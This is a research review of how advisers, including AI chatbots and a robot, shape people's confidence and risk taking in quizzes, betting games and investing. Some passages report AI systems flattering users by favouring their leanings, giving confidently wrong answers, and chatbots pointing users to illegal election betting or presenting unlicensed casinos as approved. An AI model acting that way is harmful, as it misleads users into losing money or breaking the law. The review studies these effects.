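The study's design produced the loss of accuracy. The researchers chose questions about details that online text rarely mentions and used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of them wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Advice from one of those models might well have made participants more accurate. The quiz therefore doesn't measure how often AI misleads people.

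The rise in confidence may generalise better, because participants could not easily tell that the model was bad at these questions. But with a more reliable model, much of that rise would have been justified, and answering would have been the right choice under the ten-cent rule. The experiments do not show whether people would have been less sure of bad advice than of good advice, because nearly all the advice was bad. Experiments by Shaw and Nave, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, come closer to answering this. Shaw and Nave secretly varied the AI's accuracy, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. The rise in confidence is therefore less likely to be peculiar to film trivia.

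The quiz did not vary how sure the AI sounded, so just having an answer may have been enough to raise people's confidence. A hedged answer might have raised it less.

### Changing how sure the AI sounds

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied the AI's stated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and whether it was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their own. The simulated AI was right half the time, while people in a pilot study solved about 26% of puzzles on their own. On eight puzzles the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, meaning it was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven it was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points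 when the confidence matched and by two points when it did not.

People were more likely to follow the AI's advice when its stated confidence was high, whether the advice was right or wrong. Those who started with a wrong answer and were offered the right one mostly switched if the AI was highly confident and mostly refused if it was slightly confident. Those who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for a wrong one if the AI was highly confident, although even then more of them kept it than gave it up.

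Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same statements of confidence, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of these results. Fregosi and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after each piece of advice, but reported those ratings only as part of a combined score for reliance. So neither this experiment nor the income predictions shows how a change in an AI's stated confidence affects people's own confidence.

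People in the puzzle experiment benefited when the AI was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a property called *metacognitive sensitivity*. Calibration alone does not guarantee this property. An adviser that is right 64% of the time and states 64% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to trust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions with an AI that had greater metacognitive sensitivity. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should provide measures of this property because users often trust a highly confident AI more, even when it is wrong.

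### When advice makes people less sure

Advice can also lower people's confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published in August 2026. Their 440 participants each had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that person, and predicted how much they would get back. They then saw an estimate that was presented as an AI's, but that the researchers had set above or below each participant's own prediction. Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and those who rejected it lost more confidence than those who accepted it.

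The study had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have happened anyway when people rated their confidence a second time. The fall may have been larger among those who rejected the advice because they were more confident to begin with and so had more confidence to lose. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of the more confident.

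Still, disagreement may explain why confidence fell here and rose elsewhere. Every participant in this experiment saw an estimate that contradicted their own, while in the income predictions the model agreed with people's first answer most of the time. Li and colleagues also found that people's confidence in their final answers was closer to the model's confidence when the two answers matched (a gap of 3.3 points) than when they differed (6.8 points). People may therefore raise their stakes more when an AI confirms what they already think than when it argues against them.

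The film quiz may fit too, because many people probably had no firm view for the AI's wrong answers to contradict. Those without AI were only about 30% confident on average. Marcoccia and colleagues treat the advice as conflicting evidence and find it striking that confidence rose, but they did not ask people for an answer before offering the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar pension product probably has no firm view either.

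Feedback can correct a person's view of the adviser or of themselves. In the weight-guessing game, people learned how good their adviser was and relied less on one who kept making mistakes. In the income predictions, people also learned how often they themselves were right, which kept their confidence closer to their accuracy. A user who finds out that a chatbot was right about last night's match learns about the chatbot but not about their own judgement. Seeing an adviser's track record also doesn't always make people more cautious. Gaertig and Simmons showed some participants the adviser's past forecasts beside the real results. This lowered use of the advice by four or five percentage points in two experiments and raised it by nine in another.

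### Advice people ask for

Most chatbot users choose to ask for advice, and those who ask may differ from those who don't. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 200 people plan four events, such as a staff retreat and a dinner party. Participants could request a plan that the researchers had already prepared with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They did so 81% of the time, and people who were less sure of their own planning asked more often. Afterwards, those who had declined the help had gained more confidence in themselves, while those who had asked for it had gained more confidence in the AI. Declining help might build confidence, or the people who declined it might have been different from the start.

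The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they randomly chose which of 300 people would get the advice. They conclude that advice raises people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. On average, people who got the advice ended up no surer of themselves than people who did not. The only difference in self-confidence was that people's confidence after the task followed their confidence before it less closely if they got advice, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.042). Since the averages were the same, this means advice slightly raised the confidence of people who started out unsure and slightly lowered it for those who started out sure. The advice did raise people's confidence in the AI.

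Colombatto and colleagues also found no lasting effect when everyone planned another event without help. This result may differ from the income predictions because of the amount and type of exposure. People predicting incomes saw 40 answers to nearly identical questions, each with a percentage attached, while the event planners saw two pages of advice about two different events, with no stated confidence.

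Advice made people's plans more complete but left them less alert to what the advice was missing. In the randomized experiment, people with advice covered 55.5% of the points in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people without it. But the researchers had removed three important steps from the advice for each event, and people who saw the advice included only 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people who worked alone.

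People who had asked for the advice copied more of it than people who received it by random assignment. About 53% of their plans were over 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 25% in the randomly assigned group. Experiments in which people receive advice without asking may therefore understate how much of it chatbot users adopt, although the two event-planning experiments also differed in other ways. Asking made much less difference in the film quiz, where people said "I don't know" about as rarely when the AI's answer appeared automatically as when they had to request it.

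## Gambling tasks with machine advisers

Gambling tasks let people choose how much money to risk. Most of the other experiments did not, though they asked people how sure they felt. A player might bet more because the machine's advice sounds confident, or merely because help is available, which is called the assistance effect. Few experiments separate the two cleanly.

### Betting on whether the machine is right

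The betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues was an early direct test of how an AI's stated confidence affects the size of people's bets. Each player judged whether 60 of a simulated AI's answers were right and bet up to ten cents on each judgement. Players won the amount they bet if they judged correctly and lost it if they didn't. When the researchers tried real trivia questions, some players looked up the answers to earn more, so the researchers invented questions with fictional premises, which left the AI's confidence as almost the only clue.

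Players bet on their own judgement of whether the AI's answer was right. Someone who saw an answer with 25% confidence could call it wrong and bet the full ten cents on that, so a large bet could be a bet against the AI. The researchers treat bet size as a sign of trust in the system, but it is closer to a sign of how well players thought they could tell when the system was right.

In its normal state, the AI was right 70% of the time. It stated between 45% and 85% confidence when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so answers above 55% were always right and answers below 45% were always wrong. A player who accepted everything above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly, and players who saw only this version managed 89%. The AI's confidence was not strictly calibrated, since answers given at 60% were always right, though Dhuliawala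 and colleagues call it calibrated. Because players saw the result every time, they could learn what the numbers meant in this game, and they evidently did so instead of taking them literally.

Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. Its players bet an average of 5 cents instead of 7. They also judged only 78% of the answers correctly, instead of 89%, and so earned less.

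Neither group bet too much. Because each bet was capped at ten cents, players didn't need to hold money back to avoid going broke, as a Kelly gambler does. A player who was right 89% of the time would have earned the most, about 7.8 cents a question, by always betting the full ten cents. The confident errors therefore pushed bets further below the most profitable level. During the five errors, the AI's confidence led players to bet on the wrong side, as one would expect from overstatement. But the averages mostly describe bets made after players had discovered that the AI's confidence was unreliable, so they are evidence about lost trust rather than amplification.

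Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
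| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single error made no clear difference to bets. After five errors, players were still betting less at the end of the game, although by then they judged answers almost as well as people who had seen no errors. Players who saw nine errors earned 43% less but bet only about 15% less. Most of the lost earnings came from misjudging answers, since these players judged only 72% of them correctly up to question 40.

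The damage also spread to other subjects. In a version that mixed trivia with mathematics, where the confident errors came in only one of the two, players bet about 0.9 cents less in that subject and 0.5 cents less in the other. Someone who catches a chatbot making a confident mistake about football might similarly become warier of its advice on pensions.

The researchers also tried to predict what players would do on each question. Always guessing that the player would accept the AI's answer was right 69% of the time. A statistical model given only the AI's stated confidence was right 82% of the time. The same kind of model was off by an average of 2.9 cents when predicting the size of the bet, hardly better than the 3.2 cents from guessing the same amount every time. Adding the player's earlier bets and judgements cut the error to 2.0 cents. In this game, stated confidence was closely related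 to which side people took, while the size of the bet depended more on their habits and their experience with the system. The ten-cent limit left little room for bets to vary, so stated confidence might matter more to bet size when people can bet as much as they like.

### Conversations with real chatbots

Later experiments are closer to everyday use in some ways but further from it in others. The film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues used a real chatbot and real money, but every answer carried the same ten-cent gain or loss, so people could choose whether to bet but not how much. *Learning to Trust* (2026) varied stated confidence more widely than Dhuliawala and colleagues did. Its simulated AI could be overconfident, underconfident, or more confident when wrong than when right. Participants watched moving dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether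 it was correct. They did not choose an amount to bet.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a varied set of 30, which included dividing money in a portfolio and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to a real chatbot, or talk to a more *sycophantic* version, meaning one more inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

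Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of cautious and bold investors closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected people with opposite leanings to end up further apart. The more sycophantic version of the chatbot brought choices together less, but did not leave them further apart than the choices of people who decided alone.

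People who talked to the ordinary chatbot also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Confidence in a decision can therefore rise while the decision becomes more moderate. This is evidence against the idea that more confident people always take bigger risks. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its tendency to agree with them.

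The experiment varied whether the chatbot agreed, which doesn't test the effect of confident wording because a chatbot can agree hesitantly or disagree firmly. The averages also combine choices about risk with choices about sharing, effort and public policy. A narrower gap between cautious and bold people could still mean more risk overall, if the cautious people moved further than the bold ones. None of these experiments both varied how sure a chatbot sounded and let people choose the size of a bet.

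### Paying for a lucky streak

An adviser can also seem reliable without claiming to be sure, by being right several times in a row. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested this with predictions of coin flips. People were willing to pay for the next prediction after a short run of correct ones. Those who did well on a statistics test were just as likely to pay as the others.

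*When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) reports a larger version, in which 750 students in Singapore bet on five coin flips. They started with 300 points, and a correct bet paid double. In nearly every session the participants supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped the coin each time. Before each flip, a participant could pay ten points to open an envelope containing a prediction, or wait and open it free afterwards. The researchers had put "heads" in half the envelopes and "tails" in the other half, then split each half the same way for the next flip, so some participants were bound to see several correct predictions in a row.

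Among people who did not know how the predictions were made, 22% bought the next one after two correct predictions, 27% after three and 36% after four. Among those who saw a diagram of the splitting method before they began, 12% bought a prediction after three correct ones and 16% after four. Knowing that the predictions were also random deterred people more than knowing only that the coin was random.

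This explanation helped less when people were asked for a charitable donation instead of a fee. After four correct predictions, 90% of those who had not seen the explanation donated for the next one, compared with 45% of those who had. Only 44 people in the whole experiment saw four correct predictions in a row, so each of these percentages is based on about 11 people. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some people hoped a good deed would keep their luck going.

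People who paid or donated for a prediction also bet about 27% more in the third round, 28% more in the fourth and 40% more in the fifth. A fair coin that pays double offers no expected profit, so anyone who dislikes risk should have bet the minimum of ten points. But people who choose to buy predictions may be bolder gamblers anyway. Chance decided who saw a streak, so comparing the bets of people who had seen one with the bets of those who had not would have shown more about cause and effect than comparing buyers with everyone else.

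The envelopes didn't show who made the predictions or how confident they were. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether it matters who makes the predictions. They showed 900 people the same 24 records, each a sequence of eight successes and failures. They told some participants that the records came from an AI predicting share prices, others from a human forecaster, and others from rolls of dice. After each record, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One of these decisions, picked at random, earned them 75 pence if it was right.

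The analysis covered 810 people, after the researchers dropped the fastest and slowest. When the AI had mostly succeeded, participants were 56 percentage points more likely to count on its next prediction than when it had mostly failed. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 points for dice. The five-point gap between AI and human forecasters was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two tests. With dice, people also expected their luck to turn, and were 14 points less likely to count on another success when the successes had come late in the sequence rather than early. The timing made almost no difference for AI and human forecasters.

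People therefore treated an AI's record as evidence of skill, much as they did a person's. They were no more optimistic about AI in general, and the typical participant counted on success in 12 of the 24 cases, whatever the source. People also weren't especially loyal to AI after poor results. When Herold and colleagues offered a final round with either an AI or a human forecaster, 65% of those who had used the AI's records and done well chose the AI again, compared with 47% of those who had done badly.

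Participants decided only whether to count on a success, not how much to bet on it, so the experiment did not test whether an AI's streak leads people to bet more. The coin experiment suggests how that might happen. If betting tips are no better than coin flips, one user in 16 will see the first four tips prove correct by chance. That user may then pay for the next tip or bet more on it, even if the chatbot never expresses certainty.

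### Taking more risk because help is there

The main robot experiment used a version of the balloon game that the adolescents played with avatars. In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 undergraduates each inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen by pressing a key. Each pump added a penny, but players kept the money from a balloon only if they stopped before it burst. Each balloon's bursting point was equally likely to be any pump from the first to the 128th.

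One group played alone. Another played beside Pepper, a robot about 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. In the third group, Pepper also urged players on, with lines such as "Why did you stop pumping?" It did this when a player stopped before 50 pumps and when a balloon burst.

The typical player encouraged by the robot pumped 1.23 times as often as the typical player who played alone, and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The statistical test for these differences assumes that players within a group vary far less than people usually do, so it overstates how certain the differences are. The difference in earnings is more reliable, with encouraged players earning about 1.2 times as much as those who played alone (p = 0.02).

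They earned more because the robot gave good advice. A player who always stops after *n* pumps earns an average of *n*(128 − *n*)/128 pence per balloon. This peaks at 32 pence for 64 pumps, and is already more than 30 pence at 50 pumps. The robot complained only about players who stopped before 50, so it pushed them towards the most profitable number. Pumping more was therefore justified for a player who did not mind the extra risk. In a game where balloons burst sooner, the same complaints would have cost players money.

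The silent robot made almost no difference to pumps, bursts or earnings. This is evidence against the idea that a machine's mere presence makes people bolder, although other studies have found that the presence of human peers does. It is weaker evidence about the assistance effect, because participants had no reason to think the silent robot was helping them play.

The experiment by Villa and colleagues is a better test, because its sham device offered imaginary help and no advice. Each participant played a card game twice, once after being told that an AI was adjusting an inaudible sound to suit their brain activity, and once after being told that the system was off.

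At the start of each round, 27 cards lay face up for one second. The computer then turned them face down and shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. Players turned over as many cards as they wanted, gaining 10 or 30 points for each winning card and losing 250 or 750 for a losing one. The device was supposed to help them track where the losing cards had gone. The researchers had rigged the game so that in most rounds a player could not hit a losing card until the very end, and in the rest a loss was certain.

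Participants expected to score about 480 points with the device and 347 without it, and after playing they still thought it had helped. Of the 27 people in the analysis, 14 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the device and 11 said they had had some doubts. On average, participants did not clearly turn over more cards when they thought the device was on. Only those who expected more benefit from it took more risk with it.

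Telling participants that AI was helping them had no clear effect on risk taking in the group as a whole, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Newswise's press release, *AI boosts risk taking via placebo effect*, overstates this result by reporting that participants took more risk as soon as they believed that AI was helping them. The link with expectations is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned conditions, because the researchers did not choose who would expect a lot. People eager to please the experimenters might both have predicted a large benefit and played as if they had received one.

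### Skill, pressure or someone to blame

People might take more risk with help because they expect to perform better, because the helper pressures them, or because they can share the blame for a loss. These explanations have different implications for AI advisers, and the two experiments provide different evidence about each.

The expected-skill explanation fits the card game best. Participants thought they could track the cards, and someone who could track them should turn over more. Their extra risk was reasonable given that belief, just as answering more questions was reasonable for people whom the film quiz had made wrongly sure. The device never urged anyone to carry on, so pressure from it cannot explain the result. Expected skill explains the balloon game poorly, however, because the bursts were random and neither skill nor a robot could help anyone foresee them.

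Pressure fits the results of the balloon game better, since only the robot that urged people on had a clear effect on risk. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the silent robot may have had no effect because players did not feel that it was judging them. But a player who knew nothing about the balloons could also reasonably infer from the robot's question "Why did you stop pumping?" that stopping early was a mistake. An experimenter could separate the effect of pressure from that of information by having the robot give the same advice once, in writing, before the game.

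Players' behavior after a burst may be a sign of shared responsibility. Those who played alone became more careful, and the typical player made 19% fewer pumps on the next balloon than on the one before the burst. Those with the encouraging robot did not cut back, perhaps because they blamed the robot for the loss. Hanoch and colleagues give a different explanation, that people learn less from a bad result when someone else recommended the choice. Players beside the silent robot did not clearly cut back either, though they had no recommendation and nobody to blame. Researchers did not ask people in either experiment who was responsible for their losses, so responsibility remains the least tested of the three.

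Changing the task would help tell the explanations apart. If expected skill matters most, an AI helper should lead people to take more risks in a game of skill but not in a lottery. If pressure matters most, a helper that people can ignore or switch off should have less effect. If sharing the blame matters most, the effect should be larger when people must explain their losses to someone else.

Chatbots could work in all three ways. A user who thinks a chatbot has analysed every past match may bet more because they expect it to be skilled, even if its tip is full of hedges. More cautious wording might not reduce that user's stake much. Explaining what the chatbot cannot know would help more, much as showing people how the envelopes worked reduced their demand for useless predictions.

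### AI betting tips in real use

In a YouGov survey, 16% of British bettors (people who had placed a bet in the past 12 months, excluding those who only played lotteries) said they had used AI for a gambling decision in the past year, such as which betting company to use or which team to back. The figure was 33% among those aged 18 to 34. Of all bettors, 31% said they would consider using AI for tips or predictions, and 35% would use it to research odds or statistics. About a quarter thought they were likely to use it to help choose sports bets in the coming year.

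These figures show how many people ask a chatbot, but not what they do with the answers. Someone who looks up odds may find that a bet is poor value and stake less, while someone who asks for a sure winner may stake more. YouGov did not report how much either kind of user bet.

Chatbots can also make it easier to place a bet. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) asked chatbots from the leading providers about betting on elections, which is a crime in Texas. All of them responded with direct links to prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. One market, Kalshi, had already taken more than $50 million in bets on the Texas Senate race. A link saves the user a search, which can increase gambling even if the chatbot sounds uncertain about who will win.

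People might bet more when they are falsely reassured about a gambling site, because the bet feels safer. *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (2026) reports a test of ten AI assistants in the Netherlands. All ten named casinos without a Dutch licence, and three implied that these casinos were legal or approved by the KSA, the Dutch gambling regulator. Gamblers who believe this may deposit more money even if they are no surer of winning. The test examined only the assistants' answers and did not track whether anyone acted on them.

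Betting companies also use AI. *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks* (2026) reports that the state's gambling regulator gave sports-betting companies until 3 November 2026 to explain in writing how they use AI and algorithms. Their answers could show which systems recommend bets to customers, but might not show whether customers then bet more or how the wording of a recommendation affected their betting.

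None of these surveys and tests connects an AI's advice with the amount a real gambler staked afterwards. A bookmaker knows the size and timing of every bet but usually not what a chatbot told the customer beforehand, while an AI company has the conversation but usually not the bet. Even if someone combined the two records with the gambler's consent, a simple comparison could mislead, because people who have already decided to bet heavily may be the ones who ask for advice. A betting company that offers its own AI assistant could see both the advice and the stake, and could randomly vary how sure the assistant sounds to test the effect. Such an experiment might encourage people to lose more money, so it would need strict limits on what they could bet.

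## Investors, trusted advisers and felt risk

An adviser who gets people to take more risk may help an investor and harm a gambler with the same words. An investor who keeps all their savings in cash until retirement gives up the higher return that shares usually earn over such a long time, while a gambler gives up nothing by refusing a bet at unfair odds. In one economic theory, financial advisers earn their fees by calming people who would otherwise be too anxious to buy shares.

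### The money doctors model

After fees, professionally managed funds tend to earn less than the market. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites an estimated shortfall of 0.67 percentage points a year, and some studies find a shortfall of about two points after broker and adviser fees. A client who cared only about returns would buy a cheap fund that tracks the market. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that many clients are paying for peace of mind. They know little about finance and are too nervous to take risks alone, so they hire someone they trust, much as patients prefer their own doctor even for routine treatment.

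In the model, an investor divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, and judges the result by this formula:

utility = E(*c*) − (*a*/2) Var(*c*)

Here *c* is the money the investor will have at the end, E(*c*) is its average and Var(*c*) is its variance. *a* measures how much the investor minds variance when investing through a particular manager, and is lower for managers the investor trusts more. The best risky share follows Merton's rule, with *a* as the risk aversion and the manager's fee subtracted from the excess return.

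Trust therefore raises the stake even if the manager knows nothing that the client doesn't. Because the rule multiplies *a* by the variance, halving *a* has the same effect as halving the variance the client expects. Gennaioli and colleagues describe trust as making returns seem less uncertain. They point out that the mathematics would be the same if trust instead made returns seem higher. An experimenter who saw only the stake could not tell these two effects apart.

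In the model, trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising, not from past performance. Gennaioli and colleagues distinguish this trust from the belief that nobody will steal the money. The false sense of protection that the FCA found among young investors is closer to that belief. They do not discuss how sure an adviser sounds, but a confident tone could plausibly lower *a* too.

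The investor from the earlier example, with an excess return of 4%, a standard deviation of 16% and a risk aversion of 3, should hold 52% in shares. If investing alone made this investor so anxious that *a* rose to 12, they would hold only 13%. An adviser who charges 1% a year and brings *a* down to 4 would raise the share to 29%. Judged by the investor's calm risk aversion of 3, the 13% holding is worth the same as a guaranteed extra return of 0.46% a year, and the 29% holding is worth 0.55% after the fee. The client gains even though the adviser chooses no better investments and takes a quarter of the excess return.

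A quarter is also the most managers can charge in the model. Two managers compete for clients, and the fee depends on how much more anxious clients would feel with the rival. If clients trust both managers equally, competition drives the fee to zero. A general rise in trust makes clients invest more but does not change the fee.

### Too much reassurance

In the model, trust can take away a client's anxiety but cannot make the client bolder than their basic attitude to risk. Gennaioli and colleagues assume that *a* never falls below its value for someone who feels no anxiety, so clients with accurate expectations of returns cannot take too much risk. Real advisers face no such limit, and the table shows what happens to the client in the example if an adviser reassures them too much.

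| Risk aversion the client feels | Share in risky asset | Value to the client, as a certain gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (alone, no fee) | 13% | 0.46% |
| 4 | 29% | 0.55% |
| 3 (the client's calm attitude) | 39% | 0.59% |
| 2 | 59% | 0.44% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0 |
| 1 | 117% | −1.76% |

Once the client is paying the 1% fee, the warranted stake is 39%, but any share between about 21% and 57% leaves them better off than they were alone. An adviser who talks this client into holding 50% has caused amplification but still done them some good. Whether reassurance harms an investor depends partly on what the investor would have done without it. For the Kelly gambler who would otherwise have bet the right amount, all amplification is harmful.

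Gennaioli and colleagues concede that blind trust can sometimes lead to too much risk, but say clients may still benefit because they gain access to higher returns and feel less anxious. They do not work through this case in detail. If feeling less anxious counts as a benefit in itself, it is much harder to say that a client has taken too much risk. But a retired person who loses half their savings may not think that feeling calm beforehand made up for the loss.

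In the model, trusted managers can harm clients who have mistaken beliefs. Suppose clients expect too high a return from a fashionable kind of investment, such as internet shares in the late 1990s. The fee is a fixed fraction of the return they expect, and the amount they invest also rises with that return. If they come to expect 8% instead of 4%, they pay twice the fee on twice the amount, so the manager's profit quadruples. Correcting them would cost the manager money. Gennaioli and colleagues call going along with such beliefs *pandering*.

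A manager who refuses to pander to clients' mistakes may earn better returns and so attract more clients later. Gennaioli and colleagues prove that if clients trust all managers equally, the managers will never all pander, because competition has already cut their fees to zero, leaving them no current profit to protect. If clients are so attached to a manager that they never leave, managers pander when they care little about future profits or when results are weak evidence of skill. So the loyalty that lets a manager calm anxious clients can also make pandering profitable.

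An AI company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra when a user invests more, so it doesn't have this motive. It may still profit from telling users what they want to hear. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured users' own leanings, although it also made their choices more moderate.

### Reassuring people about a risky option

Sun, Gibbert and colleagues (2016), in *Are Financial Advisors Money Doctors or Charlatans?*, tested the idea online. In their first experiment, 721 people each made 100 investments, each time choosing between two boxes. One box always paid the same amount, and the other's payout varied and could be a loss. Participants had to learn this by trying the boxes. Most could also click on an adviser, whose recommendation then stayed on the screen. The adviser recommended the risky box to some people and the safe one to others.

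The odds that people chose the risky box were five times as high after advice to take it as before, and the odds that they chose the safe box were 2.8 times as high after advice to take that one. Someone who had been choosing each box half the time would take the risky box 83% of the time after risky advice, or the safe box 73% of the time after cautious advice.

The adviser gave the same advice whether or not it was true. In one version of the game, the risky box paid 75 cents on average and the safe one always paid 50, so anyone who chose the risky box all 100 times would almost certainly have earned more. In another version, the risky box averaged 50 cents and the safe one paid 75, so the same choice would almost certainly have earned less. Risky advice had more influence than cautious advice in both versions, although taking more risk was a good decision only in the first. Participants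 also rated the adviser about as helpful when the advice was wrong as when it was right, even though people who played without an adviser tended to work out which box was better.

The comparison before and after advice has a weakness, because participants decided when to ask. Someone who was already about to change boxes might have asked for advice first. This is less of a problem for the comparison between risky and cautious advice, since the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other.

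The second experiment, with 387 people, varied the wording. The safe box always paid 5 cents, while the risky one averaged 10 cents with a standard deviation of a dollar. Some participants saw only an instruction to choose a particular box. Others got a justification. The one for the risky box said that its returns were greater in the long run and that after a large loss "you will earn it back if you keep choosing it".

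People apparently needed a reason to follow advice to take a risk, but not to follow cautious advice. Telling them to take the risky box had no detectable effect without a justification, but with one it made the odds of choosing that box about ten times as high. Telling them to take the safe box roughly tripled the odds of choosing it without a justification and roughly doubled them with one.

The promise that losses will be recovered expresses certainty, so this experiment comes closer than most research on financial advice to testing how stated confidence affects risk. The promise was also false, because someone who chose the risky box all 100 times had about a one in six chance of an overall loss and about a three in ten chance of earning less than the safe box would have paid.

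But the justification also included a true and useful fact, that the risky box paid more on average. Participants could hardly have discovered this, because the swings in the box's payouts were about 20 times as large as the difference in average pay. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to trust, but they did not ask participants in this experiment how much they trusted the adviser. To test reassurance more fairly, researchers could tell everyone the two averages, then promise some people that they would recover any losses and tell others about the one in six chance of an overall loss.

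The extra risk was probably worthwhile for most participants. Their bonus was 15% of what they earned in the game, so always taking the risky box would have paid $1.50 on average, compared with 75 cents for always playing safe. Few people have reason to be cautious over such a small sum. The adviser overstated the case for a choice that was right anyway, but the same overstatement would be much more dangerous in advice about someone's pension.

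A smaller experiment, with 104 people, tested the effect of fees. One adviser had earlier given good advice with reasons, and the other had given bad advice without any. When both charged 50 cents, 20 of the 23 people who bought advice chose the better adviser. When that adviser charged a dollar, 27 of 36 buyers did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the price made no difference, but the numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The participants had also seen evidence that one adviser was better, whereas in the money doctors model, trust does not depend on an adviser's results.

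### Trust that says nothing about the odds

Germann, Mertes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and delegated investing*, removed the problem of information by telling everyone the exact odds. The main experiment had 114 participants, nearly all of them students in Mannheim, according to an earlier draft of the same title (Germann, Loos and Weber, 2018).

Participants first played a *trust game*. One player could send any part of 100 tokens to a stranger, the experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. Each participant then made two investments, each through a different participant acting as a money manager. The investors saw how much each manager had been willing to give back in the trust game. The managers had no influence on the investments. Both offered a safe asset that earned nothing and a risky one with an average return of 6% and a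 standard deviation of 20%. The more generous manager charged 1.5%, and the less generous one 0.75%.

On average, participants put 46% of their tokens into the risky asset with the more generous manager and 29% with the less generous one. When the two managers were equally generous, participants instead invested more with the cheaper one (33% against 26%). The difference in risky investment grew with the difference in generosity. In a further task, participants said they would invest as much with a more trustworthy manager who charged a 1.95% fee as with the other manager at 0.75%, though no money depended on these answers.

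By Merton's rule, a share of 29% at the lower fee implies a risk aversion of about 4.5, and a share of 46% at the higher fee implies about 2.4. The same people, who knew the true odds, therefore behaved as if they had two different attitudes to risk. This makes their warranted stake hard to determine, because its definition assumes a constant attitude to risk. They may have really wanted 46% once they felt safe, or 29% may have been their considered choice, which an irrelevant act of generosity raised to 46%.

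The small sums support the first view. The 100 tokens were worth €5, and someone who could easily afford to lose a euro or two had little reason to keep more than half of them in an asset that earned nothing. So trust led participants to invest a more sensible amount, but also to accept the higher fee. Investing 46% of the tokens would have given an expected return of about 2.4% with the cheaper manager, compared with 2.1% with the trusted one. The smaller share that participants actually invested with the cheaper manager gave an expected return of 1.5%.

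Lower felt risk may not explain the whole gap. About half the participants said they had invested more with generous managers to reward them, even though the managers gained nothing from it. Among the 36 who said they did not want to reward them, the gap between the two managers was only nine percentage points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). More than half of all participants also believed, contrary to the instructions, that trustworthy managers could deliver better returns. Among the 36 who did not believe this, the gap was 14 points and statistically significant. Germann and colleagues asked these questions only after the investments, so some participants may have been justifying choices they had already made.

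The published study included further experiments that partly answer these objections. UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees*, an article from one researcher's university, says the team showed the trust game's results to new participants who had less reason to reward the managers. Another experiment used pictures of managers to prompt judgements of trust. People also took more risk with trusted managers when both managers charged the same. Germann and colleagues conclude that trust can change behaviour simply by making people less averse to risk.

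The participants knew the exact odds, so the trusted manager cannot have made them better informed. If a stranger's generosity in an unrelated game can raise the risky share by more than half, an adviser's confident manner might raise it too. But generosity is a different signal from confidence, and the managers in the trust game said nothing.

### Risk that lasts only as long as the trust

Putting more of their savings into the stock market helps long-term savers only if they keep the money there through bad years. Weber and Dorn found that investors who had left all their share investments to fund managers before the 2008 financial crisis were almost twice as likely to leave the stock market during it as investors who held individual shares. They found this both among 40,000 clients of a large German bank and in a survey of US households. Households that had relied on advisers before the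 crisis but not afterwards were especially likely to have sold all their share funds.

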